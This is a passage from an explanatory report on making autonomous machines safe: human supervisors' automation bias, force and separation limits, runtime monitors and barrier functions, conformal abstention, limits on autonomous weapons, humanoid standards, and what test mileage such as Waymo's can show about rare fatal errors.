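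Frequent false alarms make it hard for supervisors to tell from a warning when they need to look. Suppose a control room gets 100 false alarms for every real one, and each takes 30 seconds to check. The staff then spend 50 minutes checking false alarms for each real one. Someone who ignores every alarm is right about 99% of the time and gets more work done, so muting the sound seems harmless until someone misses a real alarm.

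In the Australian experiment, many trainees said that after they noticed the first wrong label, they no longer trusted the later ones, including those that were correct. This is indirect evidence, because labels are not alarms and the trainees were describing their own reactions. None of these experiments followed supervisors through weeks of routine work, when boredom and alarm fatigue would matter most.

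### Who takes the blame

A supervisor who misses an error is easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) develops the idea from high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. According to a summary of her work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system's reputation.

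Airline pilots are an example, because US regulations make them responsible for the aircraft's operation throughout a flight even though software controls it for most of that time, according to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016). The idea also fits two cases described earlier, in which prosecutors charged the Uber safety driver but not the company, and an army board recommended reprimanding the officer whose order led a Patriot launcher to fire.

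Kahn and colleagues place more weight on the operator. They describe automation bias as mainly a problem of human factors and training, and think critics too often blame the software for human error. They make an exception for organisations that tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

One way to judge who is at fault is to ask whether most attentive, well-trained people would have caught the error with the same screen and the same number of seconds. If most would have missed it, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the job. The Uber case is mixed. A driver watching the road would have had a better chance of saving Elaine Herzberg, but Uber could have foreseen that someone alone in a car that rarely needed help would stop watching.

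The moral crumple zone also weakens the incentive to improve supervision, because a supervisor who catches no errors can still be worth employing if they take the blame when something goes wrong.

### Whether better interfaces and training help

Defenders of human supervision blame these failures on how the supervision is set up. They argue that supervisors could do much better if the interface showed them evidence, they had fewer cases to review, and they were trained to disagree with the machine.

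The case for showing evidence is the strongest. In the Israeli study, more detailed information eliminated the gap in approval between strikes recommended by the machine and those recommended by human officers. According to the abstract, participants also evaluated the recommendations more thoughtfully. But an explanation that makes soldiers approve more strikes protects civilians only if the additional strikes are lawful and correctly aimed. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify an output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For the sentry gun, a replay of the man digging would therefore probably help more than a sentence explaining why the software classified him as armed.

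Designers can also make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this "cognitive forcing" reduced overtrust in AI advice about healthy meals. They suggest requiring people to deliberate for a period first, or showing the advice only on request. Their results cast doubt on the first suggestion, because their participants committed to an answer before hearing the robot's, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. It may be more useful to record the supervisor's first answer and, if the software disagrees, have the system hold the action and ask a second person who has seen neither answer.

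There is less evidence for limiting workload, because none of these experiments varied the number of cases per person. Horowitz and Kahn made some trials harder by shortening the time and hiding more of the aircraft, which raised the share of changed answers by only about 3.5 percentage points. That result is weak evidence about a full shift, and staffing calculations make a more persuasive case. Shereshevsky's illustration is an AI system that generates 50 targets a day, where a traditional process might find 100 in a year. Reviewing 50 targets for 30 minutes each takes 25 hours, which requires five people if each can concentrate for about six hours. At 20 seconds each, one person finishes in 17 minutes. An organisation that wants the longer review has to make the software hold back new targets when the reviewers are busy, or they will have to rush to keep up.

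The cadets made fewer than half as many automation-bias errors as the public, which suggests that training may help. They also responded appropriately to how well the adviser had been tested, changing their answers almost twice as often for one described as thoroughly tested as for one still in testing. But Kahn and colleagues did not randomly assign people to West Point, and the two surveys were three years apart. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to guessing. Neither practice scores nor AI background predicted automation bias in the statistical model, so the difference may come from something else about the cadets, which could be their military training or the kind of person who applies to West Point.

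An organisation could extend training for disagreement by planting known errors in supervisors' ordinary work. If one output in 50 were a planted mistake, about a quarter of the suspicious supervisor's doubts would be justified, up from 2%. The organisation could also measure how many mistakes its supervisors catch with far fewer reviews. Collecting 100 mistakes would take about 5,000 reviews, compared with about 100,000 at the natural rate of one in 1,000. None of these studies tested this method, and supervisors might learn to recognise the planted errors. The software would also have to intercept every approval of a planted target before it reached the weapon, or the exercise could kill someone.

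## Engineering safeguards that hold when classification fails

When software mislabels a person and the supervisor misses the mistake, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the label can still prevent an injury. For example, a robot arm too weak to break a bone is no more dangerous when its software mistakes a worker for a box. Other safeguards depend on more information about the surroundings, any of which can be wrong.

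| Safeguard | Information it depends on | Whom it can fail to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on force, speed and energy | What a human body can withstand, and the robot's weight and tool | Someone cut by a knife in the gripper |
| Separation monitoring | Whether anything is nearby | Someone outside the sensor's view |
| Runtime monitor | Where nearby objects are | Someone whose position is wrong or missing |
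| Abstention | How uncertain the software is | Someone mislabelled with high confidence |

### Limits on force, speed and energy

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published limits for contact between robots and people in 2016, in a specification called ISO/TS 15066. In 2025 it moved most of this material into ISO 10218-2, its standard for installing industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new editions. The new standard gives force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. The table of limits is officially guidance, but the binding text refers to it and requires installers to measure contact forces and pressures.

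The limits differ for transient contact, in which the robot hits someone who can recoil, and quasi-static contact, in which it clamps part of the body against something and the person cannot get away.

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how engineers turn a force limit into a speed limit. They treat the body region as a spring with stiffness k that can withstand a force F_max, so it can absorb an energy of F_max² / 2k. The energy of the impact depends on the robot's speed and on the effective masses of the robot (m_r) and the body region (m_h). Setting the two energies equal gives

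v_max = F_max / √(μk), where μ = m_r m_h / (m_r + m_h)

In an invented example, a body region can withstand 200 newtons, has a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and has an effective mass of 40 kg. A robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kg could hit it at up to 0.45 m/s without exceeding that force, but an arm with an effective mass of 40 kg could hit it at only 0.28 m/s. Heavier arms therefore have to move more slowly.

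The calculation doesn't use a label or a detection, so the limit is the same for a person, a box or empty air. A low limit on clamping force might have saved the man whom a robot pressed against a conveyor belt in Goseong, if the robot could still have done its job with so little force.

Many machines are too heavy for this approach. With the same invented values, a one-tonne forklift would have to stay below about 0.2 m/s, and even then it could crush someone against a wall unless it also limited its pushing force. An arm that presses gently enough for bare skin can still push a knife through a hand, so the new standard covers rounded edges and soft surfaces as well as force. It also requires a specific assessment of contact with the face and head.

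ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for robot manufacturers, now has a separate class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the control systems for these robots have to meet less demanding requirements.

### Keeping a distance from anything nearby

A robot that is too fast or heavy for force limits can keep away from people instead. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which a horizontal laser scanner monitors two fields around the robot. The robot slows down when someone enters the outer field and stops when they enter the inner one. The scanner doesn't need to classify what it detects, so the robot also stops if a worker leaves a pallet in the inner field.

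The inner field has to be large enough for the robot to stop before a person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for this distance in its clause on speed and separation monitoring, listed as 5.5.4 in ISO's *Robots and robotic devices*. The requirements are now in clause 5.14.5 of ISO 10218-2, and the contents list published by ISO (2025) shows the separation distance in Annex L, which is binding. In simplified form, the formula is

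S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z

- v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person.
- T_r is the reaction time, from the person's arrival in the field to the start of braking.
- T_s is the time the robot takes to stop, and S_s is the distance it covers while stopping.
- C is the intrusion distance, which allows for a hand or arm reaching into the field before the sensor registers it.
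- Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot approaching at 1.0 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, then takes another 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. C and Z together add 0.2 metres. The table shows the required distance with and without a filter that waits another half-second to confirm each detection.

| Part of the distance | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.6 s |
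|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 0.8 m | 1.6 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.1 m | 0.6 m |
| Robot's movement while braking | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Intrusion and position errors | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Total | 1.3 m | 2.6 m |

The half-second filter doubles the distance the field must cover. If an engineer added the filter to reduce needless stops but left the field at 1.3 metres, a person could walk into the robot while it was still moving.

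The required distance also depends on the assumed walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. In the example above, that speed would cut the distance from 1.3 to 0.9 metres. Someone running at 3 m/s would need 2.0 metres.

A scanner also protects only the space it covers. A field at leg height around a machine would not detect a worker already standing on top of the machine, like the one Layne describes on the robot of an injection moulding machine. Some installations mute the sensor, briefly suspending its protection so that a pallet can pass without stopping the robot. The system then has to tell a pallet from a person, so classification matters again. ISO 10218-2 has a separate clause on muting.

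Keeping a robot at a safe distance from people can greatly reduce its output. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a robot arm repeating a job near a person for 15,000 seconds (a little over four hours). With a standard separation monitor, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed only 41 laps of its route. A factory losing that much work would have a strong incentive to shrink the protective field.

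### How a runtime monitor takes over

A runtime monitor lets a complex controller run the robot most of the time and overrides it when danger is close. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe a common design, called Simplex, with a high-performance controller that nobody trusts completely, a simple safe controller and a monitor that chooses between them. It works as follows:

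1. The high-performance controller, which may include a neural network, computes a command from the sensor data.
2. The monitor checks whether the safe controller could still bring the robot out of danger from its current position and speed.
3. If so, the high-performance controller's command goes to the motors.
4. If the robot is about to reach a state from which the safe controller could not recover, the monitor disconnects the high-performance controller and lets the safe one act, for example by braking.
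5. The monitor returns control only when the robot is well clear of the limit. Otherwise the two controllers might keep switching back and forth.

The fourth step works only if the switch happens early enough. Suppose a forklift is moving at 2 m/s, its brakes slow it by 1 m/s every second, and the switch takes 0.3 seconds. It travels 0.6 metres before braking and 2 metres while braking, so the monitor must act at least 2.6 metres from an obstacle. If it acts at 2 metres, the forklift hits the obstacle at about 1.1 m/s. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, likewise lists enough lead time and a region from which the robot is proven able to recover as conditions for safe switching.

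Nesti and colleagues ran a neural network controller and a safe controller on one chip but isolated them, so that a late or faulty output from the neural network could not block the safe controller. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover with a camera and laser scanner. In both tests, the safe controller prevented faults caused by the neural network.

Volvo's emergency braking could have served as this kind of backup for the Uber car in Tempe, but Uber's design had switched it off.

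A monitor that relies on the main software's list of objects will miss the same people. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe an alternative for cars, in which a separate laser-based detector looks for obstacles without classifying them. It can guarantee detection only of objects that are tall enough for their distance. At distance x, an object's height y must satisfy

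y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm.

Suppose, using invented values, that k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres. The detector would then be guaranteed to find a child one metre tall from 90 metres away, but a person lying on the road, 25 cm high, from only 15 metres. A car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² can stop within 15 metres only if it is going no faster than about 41 km/h. Above that speed, the guarantee would not cover someone lying in the road. A car's safe speed therefore depends on the smallest obstacle it has to detect.

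An earlier version of this monitor could override the main software only by stopping the car. The new version sends the violated limits back to the main software, which proposes another action. If that action passes the check, the car takes it. Otherwise, the car falls back to an action that the monitor can verify as safe. The filters on language-model plans worked similarly, since rejecting a step often led to a better one.

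Bansal and colleagues also let the monitor use the main software's estimate of lane positions, under conditions meant to preserve the guarantee. Separating the obstacle detector from the lane detector prevents an error in one from corrupting the other. But the monitor checks only whether an obstacle exists, so a car can still misjudge what a detected person will do next.

### Control barrier functions and the person who is missing

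A runtime monitor can intervene more gently by adjusting the planned command instead of switching to another controller. Many do this with a control barrier function. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the safety limit and negative beyond it. The filter then changes the planned command as little as possible to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive constant. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a rule of this form.

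Suppose h is the distance to a worker minus 0.5 metres, and α is 1 per second. When the worker is 2.5 metres away, h is 2, so the gap may shrink at up to 2 m/s. At one metre the limit is 0.5 m/s, and at half a metre the gap may not shrink at all. If the robot starts in a safe state and the rule always holds, it stays safe, because h can approach zero but never become negative. A larger α lets the robot approach faster and brake later.

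This simple version ignores the robot's braking distance. Parma and colleagues therefore define h as the smallest gap that would occur if the robot started an emergency stop now, minus a 25 cm margin. Their system locates 18 points on the person's body with a camera and recalculates the allowed motion 500 times a second. If no command satisfies the rule, the robot brakes as hard as it can.

In the simulation where the standard monitor completed 41 laps, a simple filter of this kind completed 994. But it often made the arm swerve off its path, and a swerving arm can hit nearby equipment or confuse the person beside it. A second version slowed the arm and reduced its average deviation from the path by 63% in simulation and by about half on a real arm. All the tests used recorded human movements, so they don't show what happens when a person reacts to the robot.

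The filter also needs the positions, speeds and accelerations of points on a person's body, whereas a laser scanner only has to detect an object.

A barrier function cannot protect a person the perception system fails to report, because h does not include that person. Suppose a worker is standing one metre in front of a forklift, and the software has discarded the worker as noise. The nearest reported object is a wall ten metres away, so h is 9.5 and the rule allows the gap to shrink by up to 9.5 m/s. The forklift can therefore keep moving at 2 m/s and hit the worker without violating the rule. The proof is correct, but it covers only the reported scene, which omits the worker. A wrong or outdated position causes the same problem on a smaller scale. If the data are 0.3 seconds old, someone walking at 1.6 m/s may be almost half a metre closer than h indicates.

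*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) accounts for this by including the probability of detecting a hazard at each distance. It bounds how often the robot travels safely but does not guarantee that it always will. Another approach is to treat space as occupied until a sensor confirms it is empty. A worker hidden behind a rack is then in a region the forklift may not enter, even though the software has not detected anyone there. This approach still fails if the worker is in the sensor's view but the sensor reports empty space.

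### Conformal prediction as a basis for abstaining

A robot can also stop or request help when its software's uncertainty is high. This works only if the uncertainty estimate is accurate, and detectors often assign high confidence to wrong labels. Conformal prediction corrects for this by using the detector's past errors to decide how many possible labels to keep.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes the standard method. Suppose engineers want a forklift to keep the correct label 90% of the time:

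1. They collect 99 images with known labels.
2. For each image, they calculate an error score: 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to the correct label.
3. They sort the scores and take the 90th lowest as the limit. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new image, the software keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.3, which is 1 minus 0.7.
5. If exactly one label remains, the forklift acts on it. If several remain, or none, it abstains.

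The detector might assign a crouching worker probabilities of 0.50 for "pallet", 0.45 for "person" and 0.05 for "wall". The software would keep both "pallet" and "person", so the forklift would have to stop or treat the object as a person.

The coverage guarantee is that the set of labels has at least a 90% chance of including the correct one. If the new image comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its error score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being within the limit. This holds even if the detector is bad, although a bad detector will leave more labels in the set and abstain more often.

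The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift. Suppose the engineers collected all 99 images by day. At night, the detector might give the same worker a probability of 0.20 for "person" and 0.75 for "pallet". The software would keep only "pallet", and the forklift would drive on with no uncertainty flagged. Darkness makes high error scores more common, so the new score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank.

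The guarantee also holds only on average. If one person in ten is crouching, the software could keep the correct label for 95% of standing people and only 45% of crouching people and still reach 90% overall. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that average coverage does not imply coverage for each subgroup. A 90% guarantee is far too low for a decision that could kill someone. Guaranteeing 99.99% by this method would take at least 9,999 labelled examples, all from the conditions in which the robot will work.

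Engineers can give more weight to examples that resemble the new conditions, but the software may then abstain most of the time. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested this on seven engineering datasets, none of them from robots. Under severe shift, the weighted method kept coverage close to the target on all but one dataset, but it abstained on an average of 85% of cases. Where the new data lay outside the range of the old, it abstained on 98%. Abstaining was right in those cases because the old examples contained no useful evidence about them, but a forklift that abstained so often would rarely move.

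### What happened in trials on robots

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) tested conformal prediction for obstacle avoidance on a four-legged robot walking through rooms full of chairs. Using simulated rooms, they calculated that they had to enlarge the detector's boxes by 73 cm to enclose every chair in at least 85% of new rooms. The enlarged boxes filled much of the room at first, but the robot marked more of its map as free space as it looked from new positions.

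In 30 real layouts, the robot avoided collisions in 90% of runs. A rival version enlarged the boxes by only 2 cm because its engineers used the average error across the robot's positions instead of the worst. It classified occupied space as free in every run and hit a chair in half of them. Correcting the boxes changes the robot's route and therefore the angles from which it sees the chairs, which the averaged version did not allow for. Thirty runs are too few to show that the true rate is much above 85%, and the obstacles were chairs, which don't move around as people do.

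Robots can also use conformal prediction to decide when to ask a question. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested a robot arm that could act, ask what the user meant or request help with the movement. The system met its 85% coverage target, and asking questions raised its success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15%. But the 40 test cases came from the same distribution as the 80 calibration cases, so the trial did not test the guarantee's main weakness, which is that it may not hold when the distribution changes.

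In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to warn when a robot arm was going to fail its current task, then tested it with changed objects, lighting and clutter. With one of the two models controlling the arm, the detector's F1 score averaged 0.41 across nine threshold settings. An alarm that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. Adding altered scenes to the training and calibration data raised the detector's score to 0.54, still below the constant alarm's. With the other model, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the constant alarm's 0.77.

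In *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026), a failure detector's performance also depended on which model it monitored. The detector raises an alarm if the robot's situation looks unfamiliar or if its successive plans contradict each other. In a task with cups, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.93 for one model and 0.63 for another (1.0 would mean that it caught every failure without a false alarm).

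*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes an earlier detector that raised an alarm only when the scene was unfamiliar and the robot's actions were also uncertain. It predicted 91% of failures. Raising an alarm on either signal alone was faster and more sensitive but produced more false alarms, the same trade-off as in setting a detection threshold.

In these last three trials, a failure usually meant an unfinished task, such as a misplaced block, so the results are only indirect evidence about injuries. They do suggest that engineers should not rely on abstention alone in unfamiliar conditions. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) gives another reason for caution, finding that some calibrated scores measured random variation that the method itself had added to the robot's actions rather than the software's uncertainty.

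### When a robot should not stop

Most of these safeguards stop the robot, which can endanger people even when the robot isn't lifting a patient. An arm that stops while pressing someone against a conveyor belt may hold them there. ISO 10218-2 therefore has clauses on preventing people from becoming trapped and on moving a robot without drive power so that rescuers can free a trapped person. A driverless car that stops on a level crossing may be in more danger than before, and a drone that cuts its motors can fall on people below.

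A drone over a crowd needs a different safe state, such as having enough charge to reach an empty field. The monitor has to intervene before the charge drops below that amount, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Programming the drone to land wherever it is when the battery is low is a specification error.

The Cruise crash showed that moving again can be as dangerous as stopping. After a possible collision, the safer default for a slow vehicle is to stay still until a person has checked around and under it, unless staying there is more dangerous than moving.

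### Limits on where, when and what a weapon can attack

The scope of ISO 10218-2 excludes military and law-enforcement robots (ISO, 2025). Limiting force would defeat a weapon's purpose, but its designers can restrict where it may attack, for how long, and what kind of target it may select.

A time limit reduces the chance of a wrong match in the same way as a smaller search area. Suppose a drone mistakes one harmless vehicle in 10,000 for its target while it watches a road that 200 vehicles use each hour. In ten minutes it examines about 33 vehicles, and the chance of a wrong match is about 0.3%. The chance rises to about 11% in six hours, when it examines 1,200.

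Limits on target type are less dependable because they often rely on the same classifier that may be wrong. An order to attack only tanks does not protect a tractor that the software labels a tank. A physical limit is stronger. For example, a missile that can home in only on radar transmissions cannot target a farmer with a hoe, although it could still hit a civilian radar.

Jamming is the deliberate disruption of radio signals, including the satellite signals that many drones use for navigation. It affects each of these limits differently.

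| Limit | What it requires | Effect of jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Search area | The weapon's own position | The weapon may drift outside the area without detecting the error, unless it has another way to navigate |
| Time | A clock on board | None |
| Target type | Sensor data and a reliable way to identify the target | Little effect on a camera, but it may confuse a radar |
| Abort command | A radio link at the moment of need | The command does not arrive, and the attack continues |
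| Continuous permission | A radio link throughout the attack | Permission lapses, and the weapon breaks off |

Even with a working link, an abort command has to arrive in time. Suppose an operator takes five seconds to notice a mistake and press the button, the signal takes half a second, and the drone needs one second to turn away. At 40 m/s, the drone travels 260 metres in those 6.5 seconds. If it identifies its target from 200 metres away, the operator cannot stop the attack.

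Requiring continuous permission is safer for civilians than relying on an abort command, because the attack ends if the signal is lost. But an enemy can then stop the weapon by jamming the signal, which gives militaries a reason to choose weapons that continue without a signal or have no link at all. The drones recovered in Zaporizhzhia and the quadcopters that Kokhanovskyy described had no link.

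For weapons like these, self-deactivation is the main protection left after launch. A timer disarms the warhead when the permitted period ends, whatever the software has detected. It can't prevent a wrong attack before then, and it can fail. If 1,000 such drones find no target and 5% of their timers fail, 50 live warheads are left on the ground. A disarmed drone also has to come down somewhere, so its designers need to choose a landing area that is likely to be empty.

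### Safety standards for humanoid robots

In a study of humanoid standards, the international engineering association IEEE (2025) concluded that humanoids fit poorly into the existing standards, most of which assume that a robot is fixed in place or stays upright without power. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* adds that falls and attempts to regain balance fit neither the rules for robot cells nor those for driverless trucks.

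ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that balance actively and "could become unstable in the absence of power". According to ISO, the standard is a committee draft under review, so nobody can yet certify a humanoid against a final version. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the working group. That would put publication around mid-2028. A parallel project to adopt the standard in Europe began in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body.

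The draft applies only to industrial workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It does not cover homes or medical robots, and a second part will address robot installation.

Home robots come under a different standard, ISO 13482, which is also due for replacement. According to a summary of IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the proposed update covers hazards and risk assessment but includes no limits or test methods. Policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues that this is a problem because sharing a home with a robot is complicated. Without a numerical limit, two manufacturers could assess the same fall risk and reach different conclusions about how heavy a robot may be around a toddler.

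China has moved faster, according to *Standards and Regulations* from the trade site Robot Today, which describes the country's HEIS 2026 as the only complete national standard for humanoids. It says HEIS certifies the robot's intelligence, whereas North American practice certifies the workspace. If that is accurate, a robot certified under HEIS would still need limits on force, speed and falls to protect people it misidentifies.

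## What testing can show about rare fatal errors

A robot can pass every test and still have an error that kills someone once in a million uses. A perfect test record is stronger evidence of safety when there are more trials and they more closely resemble real use.

### The rule of three

Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes n trials without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out a failure rate if it would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out therefore satisfies

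(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials with no failures. For 300 weapon trials, the bound is 1%. A weapon with a true error rate of 0.5% would have a 22% chance of passing all 300, and it would attack about five wrong targets in 1,000 uses. If the weapon made one mistake in the 300 trials, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n, or 1.6%.

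Repeating similar trials adds little. Suppose testers run 30 trials in each of ten scenes, and the software always gives the same answer in the same scene. They have only ten independent trials, so even with no errors the upper bound on the error rate is 26% (the 3/n shortcut is too rough for such a small number). What counts as a trial also matters, because a drone may examine 20,000 harmless objects in one flight over a town. To show that it mistakes fewer than one in 10,000 for its target, testers need about 30,000 varied harmless objects and no wrong matches.

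*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, is the best-known application of this reasoning to driverless cars. If human drivers cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet must drive about 250 million miles without a death before anyone can be 95% confident that its death rate is lower. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph about 12.5 years.

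The required test distance grows as human driving gets safer. The American fatality rate fell from 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 to 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA (2026), which raises the required distance from about 252 million to 273 million miles.

Measuring a death rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same fleet. Injuries are far more common, with 77 reported per 100 million miles in 2013, so about four million injury-free miles would be enough to show a rate lower than that.

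### What Waymo's mileage shows about injuries

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its published rates imply about 180 such crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers.

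Waymo has to report even minor collisions to NHTSA, but many human drivers never report theirs. The company therefore raises the human injury figures to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be roughly 74%. Waymo counts every crash in which one of its cars made contact with something while in traffic, regardless of fault.

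The company also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and then hits a human-driven car has the same record as either of them. Dividing crashes by miles would make the driverless car look twice as dangerous as the human drivers.

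The human figures come from the counties where Waymo operates and leave out freeways. Waymo weights them by where its cars drive, because some streets are much more dangerous than others. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by five Waymo researchers including Scanlon and Kusano, reports that during early testing in San Francisco, Waymo's cars drove in areas where human crash rates were below the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars moved into busier districts, and the human crash rate for comparable driving was more than 30% above the average.

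The comparison does not adjust for time of day. It also includes old human-driven cars with fewer safety features, although a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo suggests this makes little difference. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

### Independent assessments

The most thorough outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving driverless cars and test vehicles from several companies. They picked out the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and compared only those with police records of human driving. They found that Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

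| | Waymo's analysis | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Human crash figures | Adjusted for unreported injuries and for where Waymo drives | Police-reported crashes, with no adjustment |
| Human injury crashes per million miles, San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles, San Francisco | 0.67 | 0.31 |
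| Reduction in San Francisco | 90% | 76% |
| Reduction in all cities | 82% | 81% |

The two human rates for San Francisco differ by a factor of five, partly because Teoh and colleagues used a wider urban area. But both methods show a large reduction, and their agreement is better evidence than either figure alone. The smaller study is less precise because it includes only 14 Waymo injury crashes. In another seven crashes, the severity of any injuries is unknown, and counting all seven would lower the reduction to about 72%.

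Teoh and colleagues also point out that about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also down by 82%, so empty seats cannot explain most of the benefit.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed reports of 78 serious Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The article found only one crash in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might have been partly responsible, when it struck a child near a school. Most of Waymo's other apparent mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. However, Waymo wrote the crash reports and supplied the mileage used in all these comparisons.

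There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on ordinary streets in these cities. It provides little information about other companies, which publish few or no mileage figures.

### Why the same miles cannot settle the question of deaths

Waymo has passed the 250 million miles in the rule-of-three calculation, and people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, killing one person. In September 2025 a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car was pulling into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital, according to Understanding AI. Another death, in Dallas in August 2026, came after the period Waymo analysed. A car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo, CBS News' *Man dies after being hit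 by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported.

Waymo's vehicles were involved in two fatal crashes in 271 million miles, so the upper bound on their fatal crash rate is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the national average of 1.1 to 1.2 deaths. But city streets differ from the national road network, and figures from Teoh and colleagues imply that about 2.2 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on the streets they studied. The upper bound is slightly above that rate, so the data cannot show that Waymo's rate is lower than that of human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

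The best indirect evidence is a 95% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death, to about three instead of 58. Cars that avoid so many serious crashes probably avoid many deaths too. But this reasoning works best for the kinds of crash that human drivers also have. A rare software error could kill people while barely affecting the injury figures.

Suppose an error of this kind killed one person every 50 million miles. It would have caused about five deaths in Waymo's mileage, close to the six fatal crashes expected of human drivers at a rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles. Yet with five more injury crashes, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still have rounded to 82%, and the reduction in serious injuries would have fallen only to about 86%.

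### Updates, new places and adversaries

Past mileage is evidence about the future only if the system and its use stay the same. In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that Kalra and Paddock's argument relies on this assumption. Driverless cars rarely satisfy it because companies keep changing the software and expanding into new places.

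In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles that could drive past school buses displaying warnings. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covered software released from 20 August onwards. This suggests that an update introduced the error. Waymo had tested and installed a correction by 17 November and knew of 12 citations and no collisions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). But the NTSB is investigating further school-bus incidents in Austin from January 2026, after the correction.

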